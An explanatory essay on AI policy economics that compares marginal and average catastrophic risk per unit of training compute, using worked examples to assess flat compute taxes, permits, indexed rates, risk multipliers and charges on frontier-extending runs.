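# Marginal and average catastrophic risk per unit of AI compute or capability

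## Why the next training run can cost more or less than the average

The marginal catastrophic risk of AI development is the expected harm that one more training run, or one more unit of computing, adds. The average risk is the total expected harm divided by all the computing developers have done. A government that wants to charge AI developers for the danger they impose on other people needs a figure of this kind to set the price, and the two can differ by a factor of ten or more.

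A training run is the long calculation that turns data into a working AI model. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. Economists sometimes use the word differently, as in Gan's (2026) *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where it means the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory has installed. A frontier run produces a model more capable than any before it. Expected harm is the size of a loss times its probability, so a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe has an expected harm of $1 billion.

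### External cost and the corrective charge

An external cost here is the expected harm a developer imposes on others. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that markets fail when prices leave out part of what an activity costs society. Factory smoke was one of his examples. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists catastrophic risk, higher electricity bills around data centres and the displacement of workers among the possible external costs of AI. It also names compute as one of the things a government could tax.

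Developers bear some of the risk themselves, because a catastrophe that ruins everyone also ruins the company that caused it. The company already considers its own loss when making decisions, but not the losses to everyone else. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, each laboratory gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the hazard that its speed adds.

A corrective charge, or Pigouvian tax, equals the marginal external cost of an activity, and Faivre and Cen give the same rule for the rate of a corrective tax on AI. For a training run, that cost is the expected harm the run adds, given what developers have already done. The charge leaves out the expected harm from earlier runs because a company deciding whether to begin a new run can't change it. If the charge equals the added harm, the company goes ahead only when the run is worth more to it than the expected harm to everyone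 else. A higher charge stops some runs whose benefits exceed the harm they add, and a lower one allows some that do more harm than good.

Faivre and Cen also report the standard objection that regulators often cannot estimate marginal external cost. According to research they cite, corrective taxes work poorly when the state cannot account for everything that affects the expected harm. This is a severe problem for AI catastrophes because there is no series of past events from which to calculate a rate.

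The average is a tempting substitute for the marginal figure because it requires only two totals, one for harm and one for compute. Dividing the first by the second gives a single rate for every run, which is the simplest form of a charge proportional to compute. A government that trusts neither figure could instead abandon prices and set a risk ceiling, a legal or agreed maximum on the hazard a developer may create in a given period.

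### When marginal and average cost agree

Let D(C) stand for total expected harm once developers have used C units of compute in all. The marginal cost of a further unit is the slope of this curve, D′(C), and the average cost is D(C)/C. Dividing the slope by the average gives

marginal cost / average cost = C × D′(C) / D(C) = (dD/D) / (dC/C).

The expression on the right is the proportional rise in total expected harm for a small proportional rise in total compute. Economists call such a ratio an elasticity, and here it is called the risk elasticity. If one percent more compute brings three percent more expected harm, the elasticity is 3, and the next unit of compute adds three times the average harm per unit. The identity holds for any smooth curve and requires no assumptions about AI. How well the average estimates the harm from the next unit therefore depends on how close the risk elasticity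 is to 1.

If harm is proportional to compute (D = kC), the slope and the average are both k, the elasticity is 1, and a charge at the average rate is right for every run. If harm instead grows with the square of compute (D = kC²), the slope is 2kC and the average is kC. The next unit adds twice the average harm, however much compute developers have used, so a charge at the average rate covers half of the harm that unit adds.

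Harm might also grow with the logarithm of compute, D = k ln C, with C measured in units of some small early run. Each doubling of compute then adds the same amount of harm. The marginal harm is k/C and the average is k ln C / C, so the ratio of marginal to average is 1/ln C. This ratio falls below 1 once total compute passes about 2.7 units, and at 1,000 units it is about one seventh. A regulator who charged the average at that point would charge about seven times the harm that the next unit adds. The average can therefore be too high or too low, depending on how steeply danger rises with capability and how capability rises with compute.

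The same algebra works with capability in place of compute, though the answer may change. The elasticity of harm with respect to compute equals its elasticity with respect to capability times the elasticity of capability with respect to compute. If harm grows with the square of capability, and capability grows with the square root of compute, the elasticities are 2 and ½, and their product is 1. A price set at the average harm per unit of compute would then equal the marginal harm, but a price set at the average harm per unit of capability would be half the marginal harm. Such diminishing returns are a common assumption. In Gan's model, for instance, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace at which capability advances from a given level.

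The identity describes small additions, but a single frontier run can make total compute several times larger. On the squared curve with k = 1, a run that lifts total compute from 1 unit to 4 raises total harm from 1 to 16, so its three units add 15, or 5 each. The average was 1 before the run and is 4 after it. Each unit of the run therefore adds five times the old average but only a quarter more than the new one. The average can be badly wrong or nearly right, depending on whether it already includes the run that a regulator wants to price.

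### Hazard and cumulative hazard

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, or per unit of capability gained, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard along a path gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe somewhere on the path is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard matters only if no catastrophe has already occurred.

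The exponential comes from applying the same reasoning to very short intervals. The chance of surviving each interval is 1 minus the hazard for that interval. The chance of surviving all of them is the product of these factors, which approaches e^(−H) as the intervals shrink. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes H as the area under the hazard curve, so a brief period of high hazard and a long period of low hazard carry the same probability of catastrophe if the areas under their curves are equal.

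While H is small, P and H are nearly equal, so adding up the probabilities of separate runs introduces little error. At high levels of risk, P falls well below H. Gan's illustrative scenario has a 75% probability of catastrophe over the period in which AI systems go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. A further 0.01 of hazard would raise the probability by only a quarter of a percentage point, because three times out of four the catastrophe would happen anyway.

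If a catastrophe can happen only once, expected harm is the size of the loss times 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. The elasticity of expected harm is then the elasticity of H times H/(e^H − 1). This second factor is about 0.97 when H is 0.05, which hardly matters, but 0.46 when H is 1.39. At that higher level, even a cumulative hazard that grew with the square of compute would give an elasticity of about 0.9, so marginal expected harm would be slightly below the average. This result is uncomfortable because it means that the same added hazard does less expected harm when the total hazard is higher. It holds only while the other hazards still lie ahead. Once the world has survived the earlier runs, the expected harm from the next run is no longer discounted for the chance that one of them would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

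### Six runs at fourfold growth

A hypothetical example shows how large these errors can be. Six frontier training runs take place in sequence, each using four times the compute of the one before. The first four each carry a 0.01% probability of catastrophe, the fifth carries 0.1%, and the sixth carries 5%. A catastrophe costs $10 trillion, all of it borne by people other than the developer. Adding the probabilities gives a total of 5.14%, which is close enough to the exact figure of 5.13% to use here.

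| Run | Compute (units) | Probability of catastrophe | Expected harm added ($bn) | Charge at the average of runs 1–5 ($bn) | Charge at the average of all six ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.7 | 6 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.01% | 1 | 2.6 | 24 |
| 5 | 256 | 0.1% | 10 | 10.5 | 96 |
| 6 | 1,024 | 5% | 500 | 42 | 386 |
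| Total | 1,365 | 5.14% | 514 | 56 | 514 |

A regulator who sets the charge for the sixth run in advance, using the average harm per unit of compute from the first five, would charge too little. Those five runs used 341 units and carried $14bn of expected harm, or about $41m a unit. At that rate the charge for the sixth run would be $42bn, but the run adds $500bn of expected harm, about twelve times as much.

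The regulator could not have learned from the earlier runs that the rate was too low, because the average had, if anything, been too high. An average over the first three runs would have charged the fourth about $9bn for $1bn of harm. An average over the first four would have charged the fifth about $12bn for $10bn of harm. The probability of catastrophe had gone up tenfold, but compute had also gone up fourfold, and the old rate per unit was high enough to cover the difference. The risk elasticity accounts for this pattern. Measured between the totals after consecutive runs, it is about 0.2 for the fourth run, 0.9 for the fifth and 2.6 for the sixth. Over the first four runs, total harm behaves much like the logarithmic curve, with the same addition for every fourfold increase in compute, and after that it rises steeply. There is a threshold somewhere between the fifth model and the sixth,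 a capability level at which the risk jumps or begins to rise steeply, and a developer or regulator may not know in advance where it is.

Across all six runs, total expected harm is $514bn over 1,365 units, or about $377m a unit. A charge at that rate would be $24bn for the fourth run, which has an expected harm of $1bn, and $96bn for the fifth, which has an expected harm of $10bn. The sixth run's charge would be $386bn against an expected harm of $500bn, which is less than a quarter too low.

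The error on the sixth run is small because compute grows so quickly. When each run uses four times as much compute as the last, the latest run makes up about three quarters of all the compute ever used, so a flat rate charges it about three quarters of the total harm. That total includes the run's own $500bn, so the charge covers at least three quarters of the $500bn, however harmless the earlier runs were. The largest possible shortfall depends on the growth factor. If compute only doubled from run to run, the last run would make up about half of the total, and the flat rate could cover as little as half of its harm. With tenfold growth, the shortfall could not exceed about a tenth.

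To include the sixth run in the average, the regulator needs an estimate of that run's expected harm, and could use the estimate to charge $500bn for that run alone. Averaging instead spreads the charge over five other runs, where it is wrong.

Charging by capability instead of compute also removes this protection, because the last run no longer bears most of the bill. If each fourfold increase in compute adds one equal step of capability, the six runs make six steps, and dividing total expected harm by six gives a charge of about $86bn a step. The sixth run then pays roughly a sixth of the harm it adds, even though the average includes that harm.

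Over all six runs, the flat compute rate collects $514bn, exactly the expected harm, so it would work well for building up a fund. But a corrective charge is meant to change developers' decisions, and for that purpose the errors on individual runs matter. Suppose the sixth run is worth $200bn to its developer and nothing to anyone else. A charge of $42bn does not stop it, and society accepts $500bn of expected harm for a $200bn gain. The flat rate's charge of $386bn does stop it, but the same rate also stops a fourth run worth $10bn to its developer, which would have added only $1bn of expected harm. Faivre and Cen warn that a poor proxy for harm can lead to undertaxation or overtaxation, and the flat rate over all six runs undertaxes the sixth run and overtaxes the fourth.

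### Step hazard and state hazard

The example gives each run a single probability, which doesn't specify whether the danger comes from making the model or from having it around afterwards. Nick Bostrom distinguished these in *Superintelligence* (2014) as step risk and state risk, respectively. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits him with the distinction but notes a few earlier mentions.

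Step hazard is the risk of moving to a new capability level, per unit of capability gained. It comes from the transition itself, and the length of the transition does not generally determine how large the hazard is.

State hazard is the monthly risk from having models of a given capability in existence or use. The total risk grows the longer that state lasts, much as the chance of a large asteroid strike grows with each year that nobody can deflect one.

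Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice about superintelligent AI to the choice facing a patient with severe heart disease. Leaving the disease untreated carries a small daily risk that accumulates (a state risk), while bypass surgery concentrates a much larger risk in a few hours (a step risk). McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, likewise treats the arrival of superintelligence as a step risk, after which total risk would stop rising, either because the catastrophe had happened or because a well-behaved superintelligence could prevent any others. For both, the state risk is mainly the danger of waiting, which comes from illness and ageing in Bostrom's case and from asteroids and nuclear war in McAleese's. Gan applies the term to the AI model instead, and this usage is the relevant one for a charge on developers, because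 a developer adds to the state risk by keeping a dangerous model in service.

In Gan's formula, the hazard in a given month is the state hazard at the current level of capability plus the step hazard times the speed at which capability is rising. This sum is scaled down as knowledge about safety accumulates. If capability stops rising, the step part drops to zero but the state part continues. Gan's baseline scenario assumes that each part contributes half of the total hazard at full speed.

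Speed affects the two parts differently. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard depends on the pace of technological development raised to some power. If the power is zero, only the level reached matters, so the risk is pure state risk, and passing through a dangerous level faster reduces it. If the power is one, doubling the pace doubles the hazard per month but halves the number of months, so the total risk for that stretch of development is unchanged, as it would be if every new technology carried its own fixed risk. If the power is above one, developing faster increases the total risk.

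The distinction between step and state hazards can greatly change the price of a run. Suppose that training a certain model carries a step hazard of 1% and that each month of use adds a state hazard of 0.2%. Simply adding these small probabilities, the run adds 2% if the developer withdraws the model after five months and 5% if it stays in use for twenty. If a catastrophe would cause a $10 trillion loss, the expected loss is $200bn in the first case and $500bn in the second, for the same training compute. A one-time charge at the start of training therefore has to include a guess about how long the model will remain in use.

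## The case for one rate per unit of compute

The case for one rate per unit of compute is that a government can measure compute and collect the money. A price based on the danger of each run would depend on guesses that developers have good reason to dispute. The flat rate set the wrong price for most runs in the six-run example, but that example gave the true probability of catastrophe for each run, which no regulator knows.

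### What a government can measure and collect

Cloud companies already record how many hours each customer uses their chips, for billing. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026) compares this to measuring carbon emissions at the smokestack. Rules about what a model can do, by contrast, require subjective judgements. There would also be few companies to charge, since only a few can carry out frontier runs, and they do so only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

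Governments also have the systems to collect such a charge. Faivre and Cen point out that companies already know how to file and pay taxes and tax offices already know how to audit them. In the United States, Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other rules for AI would need enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

A single rate leaves companies little to lobby for except a lower rate. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, expects requests to exempt medical AI, climate modelling and national security, and warns that each exemption is a target for lobbyists. He means this as an objection to taxing compute at all, but it is also a reason to allow no exemptions if there is a tax. A charge that varied with the estimated danger of each run would give companies far more to argue about.

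A single rate also minimizes the value the industry loses for any given reduction in compute, because each developer gives up only the computing that is worth less to it than the rate. Tradable permits have the same effect, because a company that values a permit at less than the market price can sell it. This works for carbon because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. For compute, it works only if every FLOP is equally dangerous. Otherwise, expected harm can rise while total compute stays the same, for example when a company with small, safe training runs sells its permits to one that is about to cross a threshold.

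Two US senators have proposed taxing the gross revenue of data centres, an even simpler measure than compute. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes a white paper from Senator Ruben Gallego, which suggests a rate of 10%, and a draft bill from Senator Ron Wyden, which leaves the rate open. Revenue is easy to audit, but it has no fixed relation to the size or danger of any training run.

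### The data tax and the argument from ignorance

Sammet and Wale wrote out a nearly uniform charge in full in *Data taxation: a proposal for slowing down AGI progress* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's. In their preferred version, the fee for a model is

fee = parameters × data × rate − exemption,

or zero if that comes out negative. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and data is the size of the training set in bytes. A developer who trains an existing model further pays the fee for the new state minus the fee for the old one. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of data, so this is close to a flat rate per FLOP above an exemption.

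Sammet and Wale find the rate by choosing the tax they want. They assume that ChatGPT has 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text, set the exemption to zero, and ask what rate would produce a tax of $1 billion. The answer is

$1 billion / (175 × 10⁹ × 45 × 10¹²) ≈ $1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ per parameter and byte.

They then apply this rate to Cancer-Net SCb, a useful model that detects skin cancer from images. It has 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of data, so its tax is $0.73. By contrast, they calculate that the tax on ChatGPT is 200 times the cost of its training run.

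ChatGPT's tax is more than a billion times the skin-cancer model's only because ChatGPT has more than a billion times as many parameter-bytes. The calculation doesn't measure the danger of either model, and the $1 billion is a target rather than an estimate of harm. Sammet and Wale call their proposal a Pigouvian tax, but it would correct developers' decisions only if the chosen target happened to equal the harm the run adds.

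The data figure also shows that a measurable quantity can still be disputed. Faivre and Cen put the training data of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at about 240 billion unique tokens (words or pieces of words). At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 1 terabyte, and the 45 terabytes appear to be raw text before filtering. Using 1 terabyte in the formula would make the rate 45 times higher, and the skin-cancer model would owe about $33. That is still trivial, but a definition that changes the rate by a factor of 45 would lead to a lot of litigation.

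Sammet and Wale's best argument is that a linear fee depends less on the regulator knowing where the danger begins. A fee that curves sharply upward could leave small models almost untouched and make dangerous ones unaffordable, but only if the regulator knew that point. Suppose the fee is $1 trillion for a model of the size that experts consider dangerous, and then someone finds a way to reach the same capability with half the parameters. A linear fee would fall to $500 billion, which is still enough to stop the training run, but a steeply curved fee might fall to $1 million, which is too little to stop anyone. A linear fee is also harder to evade, because splitting the data into batches doesn't change the total.

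This is a good argument for a linear fee if the fee is meant to be prohibitive, because a fee set far too high to pay would still be too high at half the amount. It is weaker for a corrective charge, which would cover only half the harm if the charge fell by half and the harm stayed the same.

Not knowing where the threshold is doesn't imply a flat rate either, because regulators with no idea where it is could still assign different probabilities. Suppose the threshold lies somewhere between the largest run so far and a run a thousand times larger. If it is equally likely to be at any FLOP in that range, a flat rate is exactly right, and a run ten times the largest so far has about a 0.9% chance of crossing it. If it is instead equally likely to lie in each tenfold increase, the same run has a one-in-three chance of crossing it, and a FLOP in the first tenfold increase carries, on average,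 a hundred times the risk of a FLOP in the third.

### Dividing the risk among researchers

An even simpler average, from a rough calculation in an effective-altruism forum post, divides the cost of removing AI risk by the number of people who work on AI. The post uses a 2017 estimate that $10 million of extra funding could remove 1% of the existential risk from AI, the risk of a catastrophe that destroys humanity or its future. At that rate, removing all of it would cost $1 billion. That is $50,000 for each of 20,000 AI researchers, though the post gives $45,000 and makes it an annual charge for each researcher a company hires. A safety researcher costs about $100,000 a year, so the post suggests that a company could instead hire one for every two researchers who work on making AI more capable.

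This calculation relies entirely on average cost. It assumes that removing the last 1% of the risk costs as much as removing the first, and it assigns the same charge to someone tuning a spam filter as to someone designing a frontier run. It also treats a one-time cost of $1 billion as a yearly cost.

The larger problem is that it is based on the cost of removing the risk rather than on the expected harm. If the total expected harm were $514 billion, as in the six-run example, dividing by 20,000 researchers would give about $26 million each. If $1 billion really could remove the risk, a government should just spend it.

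### Permits that companies can trade

A permit system sets a quantity and lets the market set the price. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose one for inference, the computing that a finished model uses to answer its users. They leave out training because they fear that capping it would damage research. Their proposal targets carbon emissions from data centres and the high cost of computing, which shuts out universities and small companies. A uniform price makes sense for emissions because each extra unit of electricity from a given source causes about the same pollution. But the proposal does not put a price on the catastrophic risk of the next training run.

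Bornstein and Bedi would give permits away, so that companies don't move abroad to avoid paying for them. Each company's allowance would be

allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Output is the number of FLOPs the company uses, and the benchmark is a standard for the power each FLOP should need. The assistance factor can reward clean energy or penalise past violations. Companies could sell spare permits or save them for later years.

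In their mathematical model, even free permits reduce computing. A company that uses x units of compute loses x^(−k) from imperfect performance and pays a for each unit. Without a permit system, its best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If permits trade at a price b, the best choice becomes (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always smaller. With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, compute falls from 10 units to about 7.1. The size of the free allowance doesn't affect the best choice, because using a permit means giving up the chance to sell it. The permit system therefore works like a flat tax of b per unit.

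The model assumes a fixed allowance, but under the formula, a company that uses more compute also receives more permits, which offset part of the price.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes another permit scheme, proposed by Larsen and colleagues, in which governments would cap the production of computing hardware and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. The charge would be harder to evade because companies would pay before they build anything. But a permit would cost the same whether the chip is later used to train a frontier model or to forecast the weather.

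Christoph's design comes closest to a charge for catastrophic risk. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of capability to decide which runs are high-stakes, and cap the total compute for those runs in each period. Developers would need permits measured in units of compute, and independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier that raises or lowers the number of permits a developer owes. Christoph compares this to requiring banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system, and money from permit auctions could pay for auditors in countries that have none.

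### What a fixed rate is worth after two years

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of it may come from better training data. A fixed rate per FLOP therefore charges less each year for a model that is just as capable and quite possibly just as dangerous.

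The drop can be visible from one model to the next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. Under a flat rate on training compute, OpenAI would have paid less for the more capable model.

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. The same report cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold fall in the compute needed for equivalent performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about threefold from the falling price of running models, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. The table shows how a $100 million charge for a given level of capability would change if the rate per FLOP stayed fixed.

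| Yearly gain in efficiency | Charge now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | $100m | $63m | $39m |
| 3× | $100m | $33m | $11m |
| 6× | $100m | $17m | $2.8m |
| 60× | $100m | $1.7m | $28,000 |

The top row uses Gundlach's estimate from *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which holds the data and model size fixed and so leaves out gains from better data. The bottom row comes from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The post looks at models that reached an existing level of capability with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to the decline in compute. Developers who are catching up can learn from the leaders' models, so their gains may be larger than those at the frontier. One commenter on the LessWrong version considers 60× too high for several reasons but agrees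 that 3× is too low for catch-up progress. At 3× to 6×, the middle of this range, a fixed rate loses between 89% and 97% of its value in two years.

An exemption makes the loss worse. Suppose a run uses twice the exempt amount of compute. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a developer could reach the same capability a year later with two thirds of the exempt amount and pay nothing.

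The leading developers' bills would still grow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year, so a frontier run would owe 25 times as much after two years. If efficiency also improved 3× a year, the run's effective compute, meaning the compute needed to match it with the original algorithms, would grow 225-fold. With gains of 6× a year, it would grow 900-fold. If harm rose in proportion to effective compute, the charge would cover one ninth or one thirty-sixth of it, the same losses as in the table. If harm rose only with the square root of effective compute, it would grow 15-fold or 30-fold, and the fixed rate would be roughly right. A fixed rate can therefore work under rapid algorithmic progress only if harm rises slowly enough with effective compute.

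Algorithmic progress also weakens the claim that governments can meter compute. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) notes that regulators would have to keep lowering any compute threshold as training became more efficient, and that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. He argues that governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough. He adds that some models become more capable when they run for longer, which a charge on training compute would miss.

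### An indexed rate and a risk multiplier

Regulators can account for efficiency gains by raising the rate each year in proportion. If efficiency improves threefold in a year, tripling the rate keeps the charge for a given capability constant. Sammet and Wale say regulators should continuously adjust both the rate and the exemption.

But the index has to be accurate because its errors compound. If the rate triples each year while efficiency improves sixfold, after two years the charge is a quarter of what it should be, and if the two figures are swapped, it is four times what it should be. Epoch AI warns that some of the estimates could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of the statistical assumptions behind them were relaxed.

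A single index may also be the wrong tool. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach co-wrote, finds that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two innovations whose benefits grow with compute. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. If that pattern continues, large training runs will gain more than small ones, and an index based on the average would overcharge university laboratories and undercharge frontier developers.

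Even a perfect index only keeps the charge constant for a given capability. It doesn't help the regulator decide how much more to charge for a higher one. Christoph's risk multiplier could do that. Under his system, a developer's cost for a run is

permit price × risk multiplier × compute.

The charge for a run equals the expected harm it adds only if the multiplier equals the added harm per unit of compute divided by the permit price. In the six-run example, the sixth run would need a multiplier about 31 times as high as the fourth. Evaluators would have to estimate the marginal harm of each run to set the multipliers correctly, and the uniform rate was supposed to make those estimates unnecessary.

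Setting the multiplier does require slightly less of evaluators than setting a full corrective charge. They have to estimate how dangerous one run is relative to another, but not the dollar cost of a catastrophe, because the cap and demand determine the permit price. A judgement that one run is about thirty times as dangerous as another is easier to defend than a bill for $500 billion. Still, the multiplier brings back the lobbying that a uniform rate avoids, since a company whose multiplier falls from 10 to 5 halves its permit costs. The multiplier also has to cover the right risks. Christoph would lower it for developers with stronger safeguards and less risk of misuse, but a careful developer may still be the first to cross a dangerous threshold.

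Evaluators also cannot test a model until it exists, and by then the developer has already taken any risk that comes from training it. Before training starts, they can test the previous model and forecast the next one, but that forecast requires estimating how steeply the danger rises.

### Could the right charge be negative?

Albrecht argues that it is uncertain even whether compute should be charged or subsidised. Pigou's rule also applies to benefits, so a government should subsidise an activity that helps other people more than it harms them. Albrecht suggests two ways compute could help other people. Companies that make or use chips gain experience that others can learn from, which lowers costs across the industry. AI may also be a general-purpose technology, like steam or electricity, that leads to inventions whose value AI developers never collect.

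With these spillovers included, the correct charge for a run is its marginal expected harm minus its marginal benefit to others. In the six-run example, any of the first four runs would warrant a subsidy if it brought other people more than $1 billion worth of benefits, while the sixth would warrant one only if it brought them more than $500 billion worth.

Albrecht's argument for a negative rate holds only if the marginal risk is smaller than the spillovers, and he estimates neither. He sets catastrophic risk aside and is sceptical of arguments from external effects in general, because he thinks they would let people assert that AI is wonderful or that it will kill everyone. He also allows that in one of his own examples, making better chips, almost all the gains may go to Nvidia, the chip designer, in which case they aren't spillovers.

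Some of the spillovers may also add to the risk. When other developers learn from one developer's work how to train models more cheaply, Albrecht counts the lower cost as a benefit. But the same knowledge lets more developers reach a dangerous level of capability with less compute, and Barnett expects this to put AI beyond governments' control.

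## The case for charging the run that extends the frontier

A flat rate charges a company that copies last year's best model as much per FLOP as a company that trains the most capable model yet. James Lester objected to this in a comment on Sammet and Wale's proposed data tax. He argued that the first company to train a new generation of model imposes a significant existential risk by advancing the frontier, while each later company that trains a similar or weaker model imposes somewhat less. A charge should therefore depend on how a model compares with the most capable models that already exist.

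Carbon taxes don't have this problem, because a thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one and should pay a thousand times as much. Lester, writing before GPT-5 came out, thought that after its release, charging $1 billion to train another model as powerful as ChatGPT wouldn't affect existential risk.

### Distance from the state of the art

Lester suggests a levy on any new model with at least 30% as many parameters as a state-of-the-art model. The levy would be proportional to how far the model exceeds that threshold. He offers these details only as an illustration, and they fit his argument poorly. Suppose the largest existing model has 1 trillion parameters and a leading company trains one with 3 trillion. The threshold is 0.3 trillion, so the company pays for 2.7 trillion. If a rival then trains its own model with 3 trillion parameters, the threshold is 0.9 trillion,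 so the rival pays for 2.1 trillion, or 78% of what the leader paid. A threshold at 100% of the state of the art would fit his argument better, because the leader would pay for 2 trillion parameters and the rival for none.

Parameter counts are also a poor measure of distance. Companies can keep them secret. OpenAI had not published the count for GPT-4, so Lester had to assume about 100 trillion. Parameter counts also don't reflect better training methods, which can make a smaller model more capable than a larger one. A levy on capability would avoid both problems if someone could measure capability.

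The argument also requires the second run to a given level to be safer than the first. It may be safer because nobody knows the properties of a model at a new level until someone trains one, whereas later developers can study a model that already exists. But a rival may use different methods or weaker safeguards, and the leader may not share what it learned. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, each laboratory's advance adds hazard even if another got there first, so a company that catches up would also owe a charge. Lester thinks a model's risk depends mainly on its size relative to the state of the art, at least until AGI arrives, but he calls this an intuition and says he might change his mind.

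Sammet and Wale worry that their tax would favour companies that had already trained large models, because a government couldn't tax those models retroactively. A charge on the frontier alone has the opposite effect. The leader pays and a newcomer catches up for free, so every company has a reason to let another go first. This incentive is right if catching up adds no risk, but otherwise the newcomer pays too little.

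Lester would prefer permits to a tax. He thinks probably fewer than five companies have a realistic chance of building AGI first, and no more than about 20 could meaningfully advance AI in general. With so few companies, an international body could decide on each frontier run separately. This is an argument for a limit instead of a price, but the body would still need some way to judge how much risk a run adds.

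### The hazard equation

Gan's formula for the monthly hazard would let a regulator calculate the risk added by moving the frontier. In symbols, it is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- λ is the hazard rate per month. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.
- F is the capability of the frontier, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can fully automate software engineering. At 1, it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
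- t is time in months, and dF/dt is how much capability rises per month.
- h(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F.
- k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves both kinds of hazard.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives an example of how safety knowledge, S, lowers the hazard. With no safety knowledge, the hazard at F = 1 would be 5.6 a month. Eighteen months of safety research at the usual rate bring S to about 1.55, which cuts the hazard to 1.2 a month. A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it isn't a probability. If it stayed at 1.2 for a month, the probability of a catastrophe in that time would be about 70%.

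### From the equation to a charge

A charge for advancing the frontier covers only the step hazard, because the state hazard depends on how long the models remain in use. During a short time dt, the step hazard adds k(F) × (dF/dt) × e^(−S) × dt to the cumulative hazard. The two dt terms cancel and leave k(F) × e^(−S) × dF. Adding this up over a run that takes the frontier from F₁ to F₂ gives

ΔH = ∫ k(F) × e^(−S) dF, from F₁ to F₂.

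The charge is then

charge = L × (chance of having survived so far) × ΔH,

where L is the loss that a catastrophe would cause to people other than the developer.

Just before a run, the chance of having survived so far is 1. The survival probability matters only when the regulator forecasts how much the charges will raise over many runs, because a catastrophe might prevent the later ones. It should not reduce the bills, since a developer receives the bill for a later run only if the world has survived the earlier ones.

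In a very dangerous run, the chance of survival also falls noticeably as the run proceeds. The exact solution is to charge L per unit of hazard as capability rises and stop charging if a catastrophe occurs. The developer's average payment then equals the expected harm from the step hazard.

The formula no longer depends on the pace of the run. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) points out that pace still matters indirectly, because slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. In the scenario, a month of safety research at the usual rate removes about 8.3% of every later hazard. A developer facing a $1 trillion charge could therefore save about $83 billion by waiting a month, and about $640 billion by waiting a year.

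This reward for waiting can be too large, because the state hazard continues during the wait. Gan calculates that a short pause with the usual amount of safety research lowers total risk only if it begins before month 15.9 of the 18-month scenario. After that, the danger from existing models outweighs the benefit of learning more. A charge on the step hazard alone would still reward a pause in month 17, even though the pause would make a catastrophe more likely.

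### Eighteen months of rising hazard

Gan applies the equation to the period in which F rises from 0 to 1, which lasts 18 months at full speed. The 18 months and the 75% probability of catastrophe (a cumulative hazard of 1.39) come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group describes its proposals as tentative.

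Gan then assumes that hazard per unit of capability grows exponentially and that three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of the capability scale. The second half then carries three times as much hazard as the first, which means that the hazard per unit triples over each half and rises ninefold in all. Combined with the total of 1.39, this gives

hazard per unit of capability = 0.381 × e^(2.197F).

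The result is 0.38 at F = 0 and 3.43 at F = 1, with an average of 1.39. A charge at the average rate would be 3.6 times too high at F = 0 and 60% too low at F = 1.

This formula already accounts for the safety knowledge developers accumulate at full speed. It also includes both kinds of hazard in equal shares, so the step hazard per unit of capability rises from 0.19 to 1.71 and averages 0.69.

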